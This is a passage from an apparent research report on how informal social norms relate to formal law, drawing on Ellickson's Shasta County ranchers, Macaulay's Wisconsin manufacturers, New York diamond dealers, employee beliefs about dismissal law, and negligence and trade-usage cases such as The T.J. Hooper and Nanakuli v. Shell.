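Ellickson concluded that Coase was right that changing the liability rule would not change the fences, but wrong about why. In Coase's story transaction costs are low, so the parties start from their legal rights and bargain to the same result whatever the rule. In Shasta County the costs of learning and enforcing the law were high compared with what was at stake, so people ignored their legal rights and started from norms. In a review of the book, Caplan (1992) drew out the implication for policy. Economists who think bargaining is expensive usually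 conclude that the government should choose the best rule for people, but if learning the rule is also expensive, people may ignore the better rule too.

### Where the law did matter

Ranchers cared very much about whether the range was open or closed, but they talked about road accidents rather than trespass as the reason, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, which quotes *Order Without Law* at length. They believed that in open range "the motorist buys the cow", meaning that a driver who hits one has to pay for it, whereas in closed range the rancher has to compensate the driver. They were wrong, or at least greatly exaggerated the difference. Ranchers whose cases went to court either settled or lost, and then complained that lawyers didn't understand the law. In a case about a car that hit a black bull lying on a highway at night, a California appeal court also ruled that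 open-range law does not exempt cattle owners from the duty of ordinary care, according to animallaw.info's summary of *Harold Shively et al. v. Dye Creek Cattle Company*.

The mistake affected what ranchers did. Ranchers who still followed the old practice of letting cattle roam the mountains in summer gave up their grazing leases in an area after the supervisors closed it. Closures therefore reduced the number of loose cattle because of what ranchers believed about collisions, not because of the trespass rule that closures actually changed. The mistake could also be expensive. One couple lost $100,000 after a driver hit three of their cattle in open range, because they had not bought enough liability insurance.

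The law also mattered as a subject of political dispute. Heinz's petition to close the range around Oak Run attracted 42 signatures. A local sheep rancher gathered 146 against it, and the Cattlemen's Association added 24. Caton told Ellis that he would support the closure unless Ellis fenced a dangerous stretch of road. Ellis had ignored gossip and complaints for years, but he now put up three miles of barbed wire, at a cost of perhaps $10,000. Caton then opposed the petition, and the board rejected it unanimously. Within months creditors were pursuing Ellis, and he left the county after ordering his men to tear down the fence.

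People fought hard over a rule that they ignored in their dealings with each other, even though extra insurance would have cost a worried rancher only about $10 a year. The book explains this puzzle by arguing that the fight was symbolic. Open range showed that the law deferred to cattlemen, and a closure would have been a public sign that their standing had fallen as newcomers moved in. They could not easily admit that they were worried about status, so they argued about accidents. The reviewer for Astral Codex Ten finds this explanation plausible but thinly supported.

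In *Beastly Neighbors*, the anthropologist Barbara Yngvesson argues that these fights undermine the book's claim that neighbours settle their affairs beyond the reach of the law. She sees the county as in the middle of a long struggle between an old ranching order and a new suburban one, in which petitions, lawsuits and feuds were as much a part of relations between neighbours as friendly telephone calls. She therefore thinks Ellickson was wrong to treat law and neighbourliness as separate. The history of Ellis's fence supports her, since only the threat of a change in the law made him act. But her argument is weaker for ordinary disputes over stray cattle, because Ellickson found no case in which the legal status of the range affected how people resolved a trespass dispute.

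### The hypothesis about close-knit groups

After the fieldwork, Ellickson (1989) proposed a general theory, in *A Hypothesis of Wealth Maximizing Norms*, that people in a close-knit group tend to develop wealth-maximising norms for ordinary problems. In the 1991 book, he replaced wealth with welfare and predicted that members of such a group will develop and maintain norms that maximise the total welfare they obtain from their "workaday affairs" with one another.

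A group is close-knit when its members deal with one another repeatedly, hold power over one another and know how the others have behaved. In Ellickson's view, rural Shasta County qualified. A small remote island would qualify even more clearly, but the customers of an airport singles bar would not. The restriction to workaday affairs excludes basic rules, such as those against theft and murder, which must be in place before people can trade. It also excludes norms of charity, which only move wealth between people.

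Astral Codex Ten describes how the book applies the hypothesis to cattle. If the Shasta norm held owners responsible only when they had been careless, neighbours would have to investigate each escape. The actual norm holds owners responsible either way, so neighbours can skip the investigation. They have to penalise owners more often, but a penalty takes almost no effort when it is only an entry in a mental account. Another alternative would leave the loss with the victim, but a rancher can usually prevent straying more cheaply than the owners of all the gardens nearby. The book adds that in the mid-nineteenth century, when California had few crops and no barbed wire, it was cheaper for the occasional farmer to fence his field, and it predicts that the norm then left the loss with him. The open-range statute of 1850 did so, but it is evidence only of the law, not of the norm.

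Game theory helps explain why continuing relationships matter. Suppose two neighbours repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier: 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 4 for defecting against a cooperator. After each round, they play again with probability *p*. One plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other's last move. If the other always cooperates, her expected total is 3/(1 − *p*). If she always defects, she gets 4 once and then 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 4 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Always cooperating gives her at least as high an expected total if *p* is at least one third.

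A family that plans to stay for generations is far above this threshold, while someone passing through may be below it. The president of the Cattlemen's Association reasoned similarly when he told the supervisors that informal pressure would not work on Ellis because Ellis had not been in the county long.

The book treats norms as one of five sources of social control, which differ in who enforces them:

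| Who enforces | What they enforce | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| The person acting | Personal ethics | Guilt or self-respect |
| The person affected | Agreements between the two | Personal retaliation or reward |
| Other people, without formal organisation | Norms | Gossip, avoidance, praise |
| A private organisation | The organisation's rules | Fines or expulsion |
| The state | Law | Damages, fines or prison |

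Several of the five kinds of control can apply to the same dispute. O'Hara paid for the corn out of conscience, and Heinz tried retaliation before he went to court. Ellickson later examined control by organisations in *The Role of Private Associations in Social Control*. Examples include residents' associations and sports leagues, which make rules and fine members who break them. The book also describes rules about which of the five should handle a dispute. Under one such rule, the Shasta norm against suing a neighbour, people are expected to leave the law out of the matter, whatever the law would decide.

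### Testing the study and the theory

Ellickson acknowledged that his sample of twenty-eight landowners was small and not random. He looked for people who had owned cattle, suffered trespasses or taken part in the fights over closing the range. They were probably older and richer than their neighbours and had lived in the area longer, so they may also have been more attached to its customs. He used no standard questionnaire, and he suspected that a few landowners had reshaped the past to make themselves look better. The specialists and court records make it unlikely that he was wrong about how rarely people sued. His evidence is weaker on how consistently the landowners practised the neighbourliness they described. Yngvesson makes a similar complaint about gossip, since Ellickson relied on what residents said about its effects and did not trace how any piece of news travelled.

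The sample also leaves open how widely people shared the norm. Two of the men whose practices had provoked the Round Mountain closure, a rancher and a cowboy who managed another owner's herd, believed in the open-range rule. They thought that cattlemen were entitled to let their animals wander and that anyone who objected should build a fence. Ellickson treats such men as deviants from a common norm, but they might equally have belonged to an older group with a norm of its own. Yngvesson asks who the close-knit group was supposed to include. Ranchers had old ties to county officials and to one another, while ranchette owners were mostly newcomers with few allies and little influence over how ranchers behaved. If informal power was so unequal, the county did not fully meet the book's own definition of a close-knit group.

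Another problem is that Ellickson formed the hypothesis after studying Shasta County, so its fit with the county is a weak test. With some ingenuity, one can argue that almost any surviving norm saves trouble for somebody. The prediction about the nineteenth century is a better test, because a historian could find that farmers in those years blamed the cattlemen, which would count against the hypothesis.

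The theory also doesn't explain where good norms come from. Repeated play can explain why neighbours keep to an existing norm, but people can sustain a wasteful norm in the same way if they punish anyone who breaks it. The economist David Friedman raised the question of origins in *The Irrelevance of Law*, his review of the book in *Reason* magazine, and Caplan called the lack of an answer its only weakness. Nobody designed the rules about stray cattle. Competition between whole societies might select good rules, but Friedman thought it would take centuries. Yet the nineteenth-century whalers also discussed in the book seem to have changed their norms quickly when they began to hunt a different species.

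Friedman conjectured that a few people adopt a useful norm among themselves and benefit from it, and that others then join or imitate them. If so, a norm that benefits people only when everyone follows it will not arise, however useful it is. Any two whaling captains could gain by agreeing on who would own a whale that one ship had harpooned and another brought in, and whalers did have norms for this. A limit on the total catch would have helped only if every ship had observed it. Whalers had no such norm, and they hunted one species after another nearly to extinction.

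The book acknowledges that a norm can serve a group well at the expense of outsiders. In Shasta County the likely losers were motorists. The cattlemen believed that the motorist buys the cow, a rule that would have put the cost of a collision on drivers, who had no continuing relationship with the rancher and no way to retaliate. These were the cases in which ranchers settled or lost in court. Drivers needed the law because they could not rely on a rancher's concern for his reputation among his neighbours.

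Differences within the county suggest that informal control weakens as people become less involved with one another. Ranchers who left their cattle in the mountains all summer were less scrupulous than those who kept them behind fences, perhaps, Ellickson thought, because they had fewer and briefer dealings with the people their cattle bothered. Newcomers were more likely to call an official. The population of the census division that included the study area grew from 3,049 to 6,784 in the 1970s, but he did not know how many people lived in the area itself. The reviewer for Astral Codex Ten guesses between 300 and 1,000, and regards the lack of a figure as a real gap, because the figure would help to show how large a group can become before its members no longer know enough about one another. Many everyday dealings are between people who know each other less well than Shasta ranchers do but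 better than strangers in an airport bar. The Wisconsin manufacturers whom the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay had interviewed some twenty years earlier had dealings of this kind.

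## How far informal norms govern trade, work and everyday disputes

The ranchers of Shasta County were neighbours who mostly argued over small amounts of grass. Trade between companies looks like a harder test for informal norms, because the sums are larger and companies employ lawyers and usually put their deals in writing.

### Manufacturers in Wisconsin

Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, studied how manufacturers used contract law. He interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, for between half an hour and six hours each. All but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin. Seventeen made machinery and none made food, textiles or petroleum products, so he warned that sampling bias might be considerable and called his findings tentative. He used "contract" to mean two practices that do not always occur together: planning a deal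 carefully, including what happens if something goes wrong, and using or threatening legal action to enforce it.

Companies planned large or unusual deals in detail. When the Empire State Building was sold for $65 million, more than 100 lawyers produced a 400-page contract. For routine orders, companies relied on standard terms printed on the back of their forms. A buyer would send a purchase order with perhaps 24 paragraphs of small print favouring the buyer, and the seller would reply with an acknowledgement whose small print favoured the seller. A clerk checked that the goods and the price matched, and filed the papers. The two companies had then agreed only on the goods and the price, and might not even have had a binding contract.

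When a buyer's printed terms conflict with a seller's, law teachers call it the battle of the forms. Ten of the 12 purchasing agents interviewed said that their terms often conflicted with their suppliers', and they usually went ahead anyway. One packaging manufacturer checked samples of its orders from 1953 to 1956 and found that 59.5 to 75 per cent, depending on the year, lacked either agreed terms or a contract. Someone who read the printed terms would learn what each company's lawyers wanted, but the people placing the orders typically didn't know what the terms were.

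Law and norm differed most clearly over cancelled orders. Under contract law, a buyer who cancels an order owes the seller his expenses so far and the profit he expected to make. All ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked expected to be able to cancel freely, paying only for major expenses such as scrapped steel, and all 17 salespeople he asked said they often had to accept cancellations. One lawyer had at first called cancellations breaches of contract, but his industrial clients objected because they did not think cancelling was wrong.

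Companies settled most disputes by telephone, often without looking at the contract, even when it covered the problem. One purchasing agent said that nobody reads contract clauses aloud to a supplier he wants to deal with again. Only five of the 12 purchasing agents and two of the 10 sales managers had ever negotiated a contract dispute with lawyers on both sides, and none had been through a trial.

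Macaulay also cited court statistics showing that private contract cases made up only 2,779 of the 58,293 civil actions filed in federal district courts in the 1961 fiscal year, or just under 5 per cent. These figures don't measure how often a broken contract led to a lawsuit, since nobody had counted the broken contracts. The interviews are better evidence on that point, although they covered only a few dozen people.

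Companies were expected to keep their commitments, and to make a good product and stand behind it. These two norms did much of what contract law might have done. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for 25 years, trading gossip about shortages and competitors, and neither wanted to let the other down. Some buyers graded their suppliers and sent the grades to the suppliers' top managers. News of a bad supplier spread at trade association meetings and country clubs. In these respects the companies resembled what Ellickson later called a close-knit group.

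Some businessmen thought that insisting on a detailed contract showed distrust and encouraged each side to do only what it required. Within the same company, sales staff saw contracts as an obstacle to a sale, while treasurers and auditors liked them as a way to limit risk. A company's written contracts may therefore be better evidence of what its finance department wants than of what its buyers and salespeople expect of the people they deal with.

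### Diamond dealers in New York

New York's diamond dealers set up a legal system of their own. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, described the Diamond Dealers Club, a trading club with 2,000 members, drawing on its bylaws and on what dealers told her. Dealers make a binding agreement by shaking hands and saying *mazel u'broche*, a wish for luck and blessing. To join, a dealer has to sign an agreement to take disputes with other members to the club's arbitrators instead of the courts, and courts have upheld these arbitration agreements.

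About 150 disputes a year reached the club. Bernstein estimated that 85 per cent settled during compulsory conciliation, but her figure of thirty to forty judgments a year would imply a rate of 73 to 80 per cent. In difficult cases the arbitrators said they relied on trade custom, common sense, some Jewish law and, last of all, common-law principles. They once ordered a dealer who had wrongly accused another of stealing a stone to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity. The dealer had already apologised privately after remembering where he had put the stone.

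The arbitrators gave no written reasons, and they kept both the dispute and the award secret if the loser paid promptly. If he did not pay within ten working days, the club posted his picture in its rooms and informed the world's other diamond exchanges, which could put him out of business almost at once. A New York court might have taken up to three years, and few dealers had enough spare cash to wait that long. The court would probably also have rejected, as speculative, any claim for profits a dealer could have made with the money in the meantime.

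The club had written rules and a tribunal, so in Ellickson's scheme this was control by a private organisation. Bernstein nevertheless argued that dealers kept their agreements mainly because of reputation. Dealers insisted that they traded with non-members on the same terms as with members, although they could not count on arbitration if such a deal went wrong, and non-members rarely sued one another. This argument depends heavily on dealers' own accounts of their behaviour.

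An outsider could have learned the club's basic rules from its bylaws, but would have found almost nothing about how its arbitrators decided hard cases. Even members complained that they could not predict decisions. Several foreign exchanges had begun to publish the principles behind new decisions without naming the parties, and some younger officials wanted New York to do the same.

The diamond trade had an unusual means of enforcement, because a rabbinical court could ban an Orthodox dealer from the Jewish community. But Bernstein's later study, *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry*, found that American cotton merchants and mills had also left the public courts almost entirely and relied on private rules and merchant tribunals. McMillan and Woodruff (2000) surveyed firms in Vietnam and five formerly communist economies in Europe, and found that gossip and social networks took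 the place of formal law there. Informal control can also weaken as a trade changes. Richman's *Ethnic Networks, Extralegal Certainty, and Globalisation* describes how lower-paid workers in India have displaced Western diamond merchants, while the mining company De Beers has begun to sell directly to consumers.

### Contracts that nobody expects to enforce

Half a century after Macaulay's interviews, Hadfield and Bozovic (2016), in *Scaffolding*, put similar questions to thirty businesses in California. Twelve, all small, did not consider themselves innovative and talked about an important customer or supplier. Their answers closely matched those Macaulay heard in Wisconsin. One clothing manufacturer's order forms gave customers no right to cancel, but the company let them cancel if production had barely started. If production was further along, it asked them to take the partly finished clothes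 at a discount or help find another use for them.

Some of the norms these businesses described were specific to a trade. A customer who orders the wrong shopping bags has to accept them, but one who orders the wrong clothes can refuse them if the manufacturer failed to double-check the order with the customer, and the manufacturer then bears the whole loss. Wheel makers are expected to inspect spokes before using them, so a supplier has to replace faulty spokes but does not have to pay for the ruined wheels. The businesses said none of these practices appeared in a formal contract.

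The other eighteen companies had between ten and 75,000 employees. Each described a relationship that was important to developing something new, such as a circuit manufacturer's joint project with a software developer. These companies hired lawyers, negotiated detailed contracts, amended the contracts as the work went on and consulted them during disagreements, but thought they were very unlikely to sue. One consumer electronics executive cited contracts "all the time" but had never expected to end up in court. Another respondent agreed with his lawyers that memoranda of understanding were unenforceable, but used them because they made clear what each side had agreed to.

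Hadfield and Bozovic explain this by a difference in custom. Macaulay's Wisconsin manufacturers, which included General Electric and Harley-Davidson, made fairly standard products in settled industries, where custom determined what counted as proper performance. Two companies inventing something together have no such custom. One respondent gave the example of a contract that forbids a company to use its partner's technology to improve its own, which leaves open whether fixing a bug is an improvement. A contract, with lawyers to interpret it, can give both sides a common view of what counts as a breach. They then punish breaches informally, by ending the relationship or damaging the offender's reputation. Hadfield and Bozovic call the contract "scaffolding" for this enforcement.

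The study was small, and the researchers recruited some of the companies through personal contacts. It also could not fully separate the effects of innovation from those of company size, because no large company in the sample called itself non-innovative. Hadfield and Bozovic make no claim about how common the pattern is. They cite later work by Bernstein suggesting that large manufacturers may now rely on formal contracts even when they buy parts that involve little innovation. If so, Macaulay's findings would be partly out of date.

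*Do Networks Govern Contracts?* gives a different reason for using formal contracts. It reports that companies in highly innovative markets use them more as they become better connected, although a theory based on reputation would predict the opposite. The contacts that spread news of a dishonest partner can also leak technical secrets, and companies use formal law to limit that risk. On this account, the prospect of legal enforcement matters more than Hadfield and Bozovic's respondents suggested.

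On either explanation, a reader can learn more about what innovative partners expect of each other from their contract than about what a clothing manufacturer expects of its customers from an order form. This is an exception to the pattern in Shasta County and Wisconsin, because the partners use legal text to work out what their norms should be. But much of that text is private. Hadfield and Bozovic did not collect contracts from the companies they interviewed, because businesses are reluctant to discuss the terms of important deals.

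### What people think the law says

Traders who ignore the law often know roughly what it is, but employees are frequently wrong about it. In most of the United States, employment is at will unless a contract or a specific law says otherwise. Estlund (2002), in *How Wrong Are Employees About Their Rights?*, cites an 1884 Tennessee decision that let employers dismiss people "for cause or for no cause, or even for bad cause". Legislatures and courts have since outlawed particular bad reasons, such as the employee's race, and a Montana statute generally requires good cause.

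Kim (1997), in *Bargaining with Imperfect Information*, tested whether workers knew when the law allows dismissal. In a written questionnaire, she described several dismissals to a few hundred unemployed people in Missouri and asked whether each was lawful. An overwhelming majority wrongly believed that the law protected them against unjust or arbitrary dismissal, according to Newswise's *Employees don't understand legal rights in firings*. Nearly nine in ten thought an employer could not lawfully dismiss someone out of personal dislike. People who have recently lost a job are not typical of all workers, but they have more reason than most to find out what the law is.

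Kim's second survey, reported in *Norms, Learning, and Law* (1999), added New York and California. Workers in all three states made similar mistakes, even though their states' laws differed. She suggested that employers' usual practices had created a norm against dismissing people without cause, and that workers mistook this norm for the law. The norm influenced workers' beliefs about their rights more than most differences in background or experience did.

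Some economists had defended the at-will rule by arguing that workers could bargain for job security, and that its absence from most employment contracts showed they did not value it enough to pay for it. Kim replied that workers who don't know the rule have shown no such preference, because they have no reason to bargain for protection they think they already have. A language model would make the same mistake as the economists if it inferred from employment contracts that workers think dismissal without cause is acceptable.

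John Darley, Kevin Carlsmith and Paul Robinson found something similar in criminal law, in *The Ex Ante Function of the Criminal Law* (2001). They surveyed residents of four American states, each with an unusual rule. Wisconsin required people to help a stranger in danger, South Dakota required them to report a felony, North Dakota required them to retreat before using deadly force if they safely could, and Texas allowed deadly force to protect property in some circumstances. People's guesses about their own state's law differed little from state to state, even though the laws differed, and tended to match what they thought the law ought to be.

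These surveys suggest that people's mistaken beliefs about the law can be useful evidence of their norms. The Missouri workers thought an employer needed a good reason to dismiss someone, which a reader could not have learned from the at-will rule. Knowing which of the four states had the unusual statute would likewise have helped little in predicting what its residents thought right. In these cases, a developer who wanted to know people's norms would have learned more by asking them what the law was than by looking it up.

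However, Darley and his colleagues deliberately chose questions on which one state's law was unusual, and people's guesses about murder or theft would have agreed with the statutes almost everywhere. Also, a belief about the law may show only what someone personally thinks is fair. A social norm in Bicchieri's sense depends on what people expect of one another, and neither study asked about that directly. If Kim is right that workers' beliefs about dismissal came from employers' actual practices, those beliefs are more likely to reflect a shared norm. But some workers may instead have heard of discrimination cases and assumed that the law covered unfairness in general.

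### Grievances that never reach a court

Most disagreements leave no legal record. In *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (1980-81), the legal scholars Richard Miller and Austin Sarat tried to count how many drop out at each stage. They used a telephone survey of about 5,000 households in five federal court districts, which asked about problems in the previous three years, generally those involving at least $1,000. About 40 per cent of households reported at least one. A grievance became a claim if the person asked the other side to put things right, and a dispute if the other side refused all or part of the claim. For every 1,000 grievances of each kind, the survey found:

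| Stage reached | All grievances | Injury or damage | Discrimination | After a divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 718 | 857 | 294 | 879 |
| Dispute | 449 | 201 | 216 | 765 |
| Use of a lawyer | 103 | 116 | 29 | 588 |
| Court filing | 50 | 38 | 8 | 451 |

Even among these fairly serious grievances, 95 per cent never led to a court filing, and the $1,000 threshold had already excluded trampled grass and most other everyday troubles. Far fewer cases lead to a published opinion than are filed, since many settle after filing and judges decide others without a written explanation.

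More recently, the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid for low-income Americans, also found that many problems never reach a lawyer. It reported in 2022 that low-income Americans sought legal help for only about a quarter of the civil legal problems that affected them substantially. This figure is not directly comparable with Miller and Sarat's, because it covers poorer households and problems of any value. Neither survey shows that informal norms settled the problems that never reached court. A worker who says nothing about discrimination may fear her employer, doubt that she can prove her case or be unable to afford a lawyer.

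### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

Law can also affect people who never go to court. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (1979), the legal scholars Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser pointed out that most divorcing couples reach their own agreement about money and children, but negotiate knowing roughly what a judge would order if they failed to agree.

Suppose a court would probably award a wife $60,000, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. After a trial, she would have $50,000 and her husband would be $70,000 poorer, so both gain from settling at any figure in between. If the legislature then changes the rule so that a court would award her $90,000, the range becomes $80,000 to $100,000. She now receives at least $10,000 more than the highest settlement she could have expected before, even though no judge has decided anything. A parent who is anxious about losing custody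 in court may also accept a smaller payment in return for certainty.

If most settlements worked like this, the number of disputes that never become lawsuits would be poor evidence of how much informal norms matter, and legal text would be a fairly good guide to how people settle. Macaulay saw some of this in Wisconsin, noting that a company's legal position could affect a negotiation even when nobody mentioned it, because demanding what both sides accept as a right is different from asking for a favour.

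The law works in this way, though, only if the parties have some idea of what a court would do and believe the other side might go to one. Divorcing couples usually meet both conditions, since many have lawyers and only a court can end the marriage. Shasta ranchers disputing a few dollars' worth of grass met neither. The innovative companies in California knew their contracts well but did not believe either side would sue, and Hadfield and Bozovic concluded that the companies were ignoring the courts rather than bargaining with a possible lawsuit in mind.

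People can also bargain on the basis of a legal rule that does not exist. An employee who believes that her boss needs a good reason to dismiss her may stand up to him more firmly than the at-will rule justifies. If he believes it too, he may keep her on. The outcome then depends on a shared mistake about the law that would not appear in statutes or case reports.

### Where formal law weighs more

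Strangers are more likely than business partners to turn to the law, because they have little to lose from each other's disapproval. One utility in Macaulay's study regularly bought heavy equipment, which the suppliers' employees installed on its property. Some of these employees were injured and sued the utility, with which they had no continuing relationship that might have kept them out of court. It faced so many of these lawsuits that it planned its purchases with a lawyer, to make the suppliers bear the cost. Strangers can still manage without the law when little is at stake, as people in a cinema queue do.

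Companies that deal with each other regularly can still turn to the law when the stakes are high. Three of the sales managers Macaulay interviewed worked for makers of special industrial machines, and their companies took care to agree on every term with the customer. Two explained that a single machine tied up much of the company's capital. The third had heard that a customer sued a competitor for more than half a million dollars because a machine was not working on time. The innovative companies in California said they might go to court over a problem that threatened the whole business, though some had never faced such a problem.

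After a car accident, the injured driver usually negotiates with an insurance adjuster, who has no personal relationship with either driver and has to justify the payment to an employer. *Settled Out of Court* (1970), a study of these adjusters by the sociologist H. Laurence Ross, found that they simplified the law to get through their cases. Negligence law required a close examination of how each driver had behaved, but adjusters generally assumed that a driver who hit another car from behind was at fault. They also often paid a reduced amount to people who were partly to blame, although the law in most states then gave such people nothing. The law mattered a great deal in these negotiations, but as what Pound called law in action, meaning the law as adjusters applied it rather than as it was written.

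Bernstein found that banks and insurers similarly led diamond dealers to use legally enforceable contracts, because these institutions had no interest in keeping the trade's affairs secret and often had enough bargaining power to insist on them. Dealers also began to write formal agreements when they left stones with another dealer to sell. Under the trade's custom, the stones still belonged to the original owner, but if the dealer holding them went bankrupt, the courts ignored the custom and treated them as that dealer's property.

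Law also matters more when a relationship ends. Macaulay thought that the most common business contract case in the appeal courts of his day was a claim by a dealer whose manufacturer had cancelled his franchise. A car dealer might still owe rent on his showroom and own tools that fitted only Plymouths, with no new Plymouths to sell. He had already lost the manufacturer's goodwill, so he could not lose it by suing. Companies that remained on good terms seldom had reason to take a dispute that far, and the appeal reports rarely showed how they settled one.

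## How informal norms enter legal text, and how law changes norms

Legal text may record what people expect of one another better than the field studies suggest. Courts often decide cases by the customs of a trade, or by what a reasonable person would have done, and their opinions may then describe ordinary conduct at length. A new law can also change what people think of the conduct it forbids. Both processes support Nay's proposal, because they should bring legal text and social norms closer together than they were in Shasta County.

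### Open standards and trade usage

An American jury in a negligence case must decide whether the defendant was less careful than a reasonably prudent person would have been in the same circumstances. Judges give jurors no further direction on this point, according to *Demystifying the Enigma* (2022), so jurors must rely on their own ideas of careful behaviour. Similar open standards appear throughout American law, and *The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) also points to examples in Lithuanian contract law and Dutch tort law.

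Commercial law draws on outside norms more deliberately. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute whose rules on the sale of goods every American state except Louisiana has enacted. Its principal drafter, Karl Llewellyn, wanted commercial law to follow what merchants actually did. The Code requires good faith, which includes keeping to reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. It also directs courts to interpret contracts in the light of three kinds of conduct:

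- course of performance, which is how the parties have repeatedly acted under the contract in dispute;
- course of dealing, which is how they acted under earlier contracts with each other;
- usage of trade, a practice so regular in a place or trade that the parties could justifiably expect it in their own deal.

A court tries to read a contract's written terms as consistent with course of performance, course of dealing and usage of trade. If it can't reasonably do so, the written terms prevail, followed by the other three in that order. Usage of trade is defined by what people in the trade regularly do and what others may therefore expect, which is close to Bicchieri's empirical expectation.

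A dispute over asphalt in Hawaii shows how much a court can learn this way. Nanakuli, a paving company, bought asphalt from Shell under a long-term contract that set the price at whatever Shell's posted price was at the time of delivery. In 1974 Shell raised that price from $44 to $76 a ton. Nanakuli had already bid for paving jobs based on the old price, and it argued that suppliers to the local paving trade customarily held the old price for such jobs. Shell had done so both times it had raised its price before. A jury awarded Nanakuli $220,800. The trial judge set the verdict aside, but a federal appeals court reinstated it in 1981.

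Someone who read only the contract would have concluded that Nanakuli had to pay $76, but the appeal court's opinion records an unwritten rule of the Hawaiian paving trade and the reasons pavers gave for it. Macaulay's purchasing agents took for granted that they were free to cancel, and a court's decision could have recorded that norm too if anyone had sued over it.

### Custom and negligence in The T.J. Hooper

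Custom also matters in negligence cases, where either side can offer evidence of whether the defendant followed common practice in his line of work. American courts usually treat such evidence as relevant but not decisive. The main exception is medicine, where they have traditionally accepted doctors' customary practice as the standard of care.

The best-known case on the subject arose from the loss of two coal barges. In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia for the north, each towing three barges. A gale caught them off New Jersey, and the last barge in each tow sank. Four other tugs with similar tows had set out at about the same time and taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater the day before the storm. Three of their masters testified that they had gone in because of radio weather forecasts, though two of them admitted that seeing other tugs go in had also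 influenced them. The only radios on the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* belonged to their masters and did not work.

No statute required the tugs in *The T.J. Hooper* to carry a radio receiver, so the courts had to decide whether a careful owner would have supplied one. One master testified that 90 per cent of the tugs working along the coast had radios. The trial judge, Coxe (1931), found their use "so extensive as to amount almost to a universal practice". He acknowledged that many of the radios belonged to the masters, but concluded that the owner had a duty to provide working ones.

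The appeal court reached the same result for different reasons. Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, found no general custom among owners, because only one company supplied its tugs with radios and the masters' own sets were "partly a toy". He still held the tug owner liable, because a radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug with barges strung out for half a mile behind it had little power to manoeuvre in a storm. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but thought that a whole trade could be too slow to adopt a useful device, so courts had to make the final decision about what was reasonable.

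The two opinions describe the trade in detail, including who bought the radios, what the masters used them for and how one captain's decision to shelter affected the next. Few other documents from 1928 probably explain as clearly how a tug master decided whether to risk a storm. A reader who knew only the holding, that tugs had to carry radios, might assume that most owners supplied them, but Hand imposed the duty believing that they did not. The judges also disagreed about what the custom was, because Coxe counted the radios on board and Hand counted those that owners had paid for. Neither recorded whether the barge owners who hired the tugs expected them to have radios.

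### What people mean by "reasonable"

Hand later expressed his weighing of cost against risk as a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), another case about a barge. If *B* is the burden of taking a precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it and *L* the loss the accident would cause, leaving out the precaution is negligent when

*B* < *P* × *L*.

If a $100 repair would remove a 1 per cent chance of a $20,000 loss, the expected loss is $200, so a reasonable owner makes the repair. Economists who write about law have treated this comparison of cost with expected loss as the core of negligence. Other scholars think reasonableness depends on the customs of the community.

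Jurors seem closer to the second view. Jaeger (2021) ran four experiments on how laypeople judge whether behaviour is reasonable. Information about what other people did consistently affected their judgements, but information about whether a precaution was worth its cost never did. This supports the idea that social norms enter law through the reasonable person standard, because jurors apparently judge reasonableness by common practice. But someone who learned about reasonableness from appeal opinions and economic commentary could master Hand's formula and still predict jurors' judgements badly.

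In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Tobia (2018) asked people for the average, ideal and reasonable amounts of legally relevant quantities, such as the interest rate on a loan or the number of loud events a year at a football field in a residential area. The reasonable amount tended to fall between the other two. For the delay before a criminal trial, people put the average at 17 weeks, the ideal at seven and the reasonable figure at ten. In a later review of the research, *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, Tobia (2026) concludes that the ordinary concept of reasonableness combines what people do with what they ought to do, and is neither an intuitive weighing of costs and benefits nor a demanding moral test. Tobia and colleagues argue that the concept has a shared core across languages and legal systems, although legal theorists have often assumed that it has none.

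If this account is right, a ruling that some amount is reasonable does not show what people usually do. In the example of the criminal trial, the reasonable figure of ten weeks lies 70 per cent of the way from the average to the ideal. The same would be true if the average were 24 weeks and the ideal four. A reader who knew only the ten-week figure could not tell these two societies apart, although defendants would expect to wait seven weeks longer in one than in the other.

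Tobia's hybrid resembles Bicchieri's pair of empirical and normative expectations but isn't the same, because a person's own idea of the ideal delay may differ from what she believes others expect.

A reader learns even less from a jury verdict than from a figure, since juries normally give no reasons. Judges' written reasons may reflect their own sense of what is normal. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) calls the reasonable person standard "a vessel for judicial intuition" and suggests that judges check their intuitions against lay judgements simulated by language models.

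### The two sets of merchant norms

The Code assumes that courts can learn what merchants want from a contract by looking at how they behave. Lisa Bernstein, who had studied the diamond dealers, challenged this assumption with evidence from the American grain trade, where the National Grain and Feed Association has arbitrators from the trade decide disputes between members. In *Merchant Law in a Merchant Court* (1996), she found that these arbitrators kept closely to the written contract and the association's trade rules. They were reluctant to let the parties' past leniency change what the contract required, although the Code tells courts to consider such conduct.

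Bernstein explained this by arguing that merchants have two sets of norms. While they want to go on trading, they follow relationship-preserving norms, which call for flexibility. Once the relationship has broken down, they want a third party to apply end-game norms, which are usually the written terms. For example, a grain buyer might accept deliveries two or three days late for years without complaint because the seller is useful to her and has done her similar favours. If he goes bankrupt or starts to cheat her, she may want to insist on the delivery date. A court that treats her patience as a course of dealing would prevent her from doing so.

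The court would also give her a reason to be less patient next time. If any favour might later become a duty, a careful buyer will stop granting favours or have a lawyer put in writing that they set no precedent. So a rule meant to respect merchants' norms could weaken the norm of flexibility.

The asphalt case is open to the same objection. Shell argued that it had held its old price on the two earlier occasions as a concession, but the jury decided that it had been obliged to. Both explanations fit what Shell did, because a supplier who wants to keep a customer will hold the price whether or not he thinks he has to. A model that learned from the appeal court's opinion would have an accurate record of Shell's conduct, but might wrongly classify a concession as an obligation.

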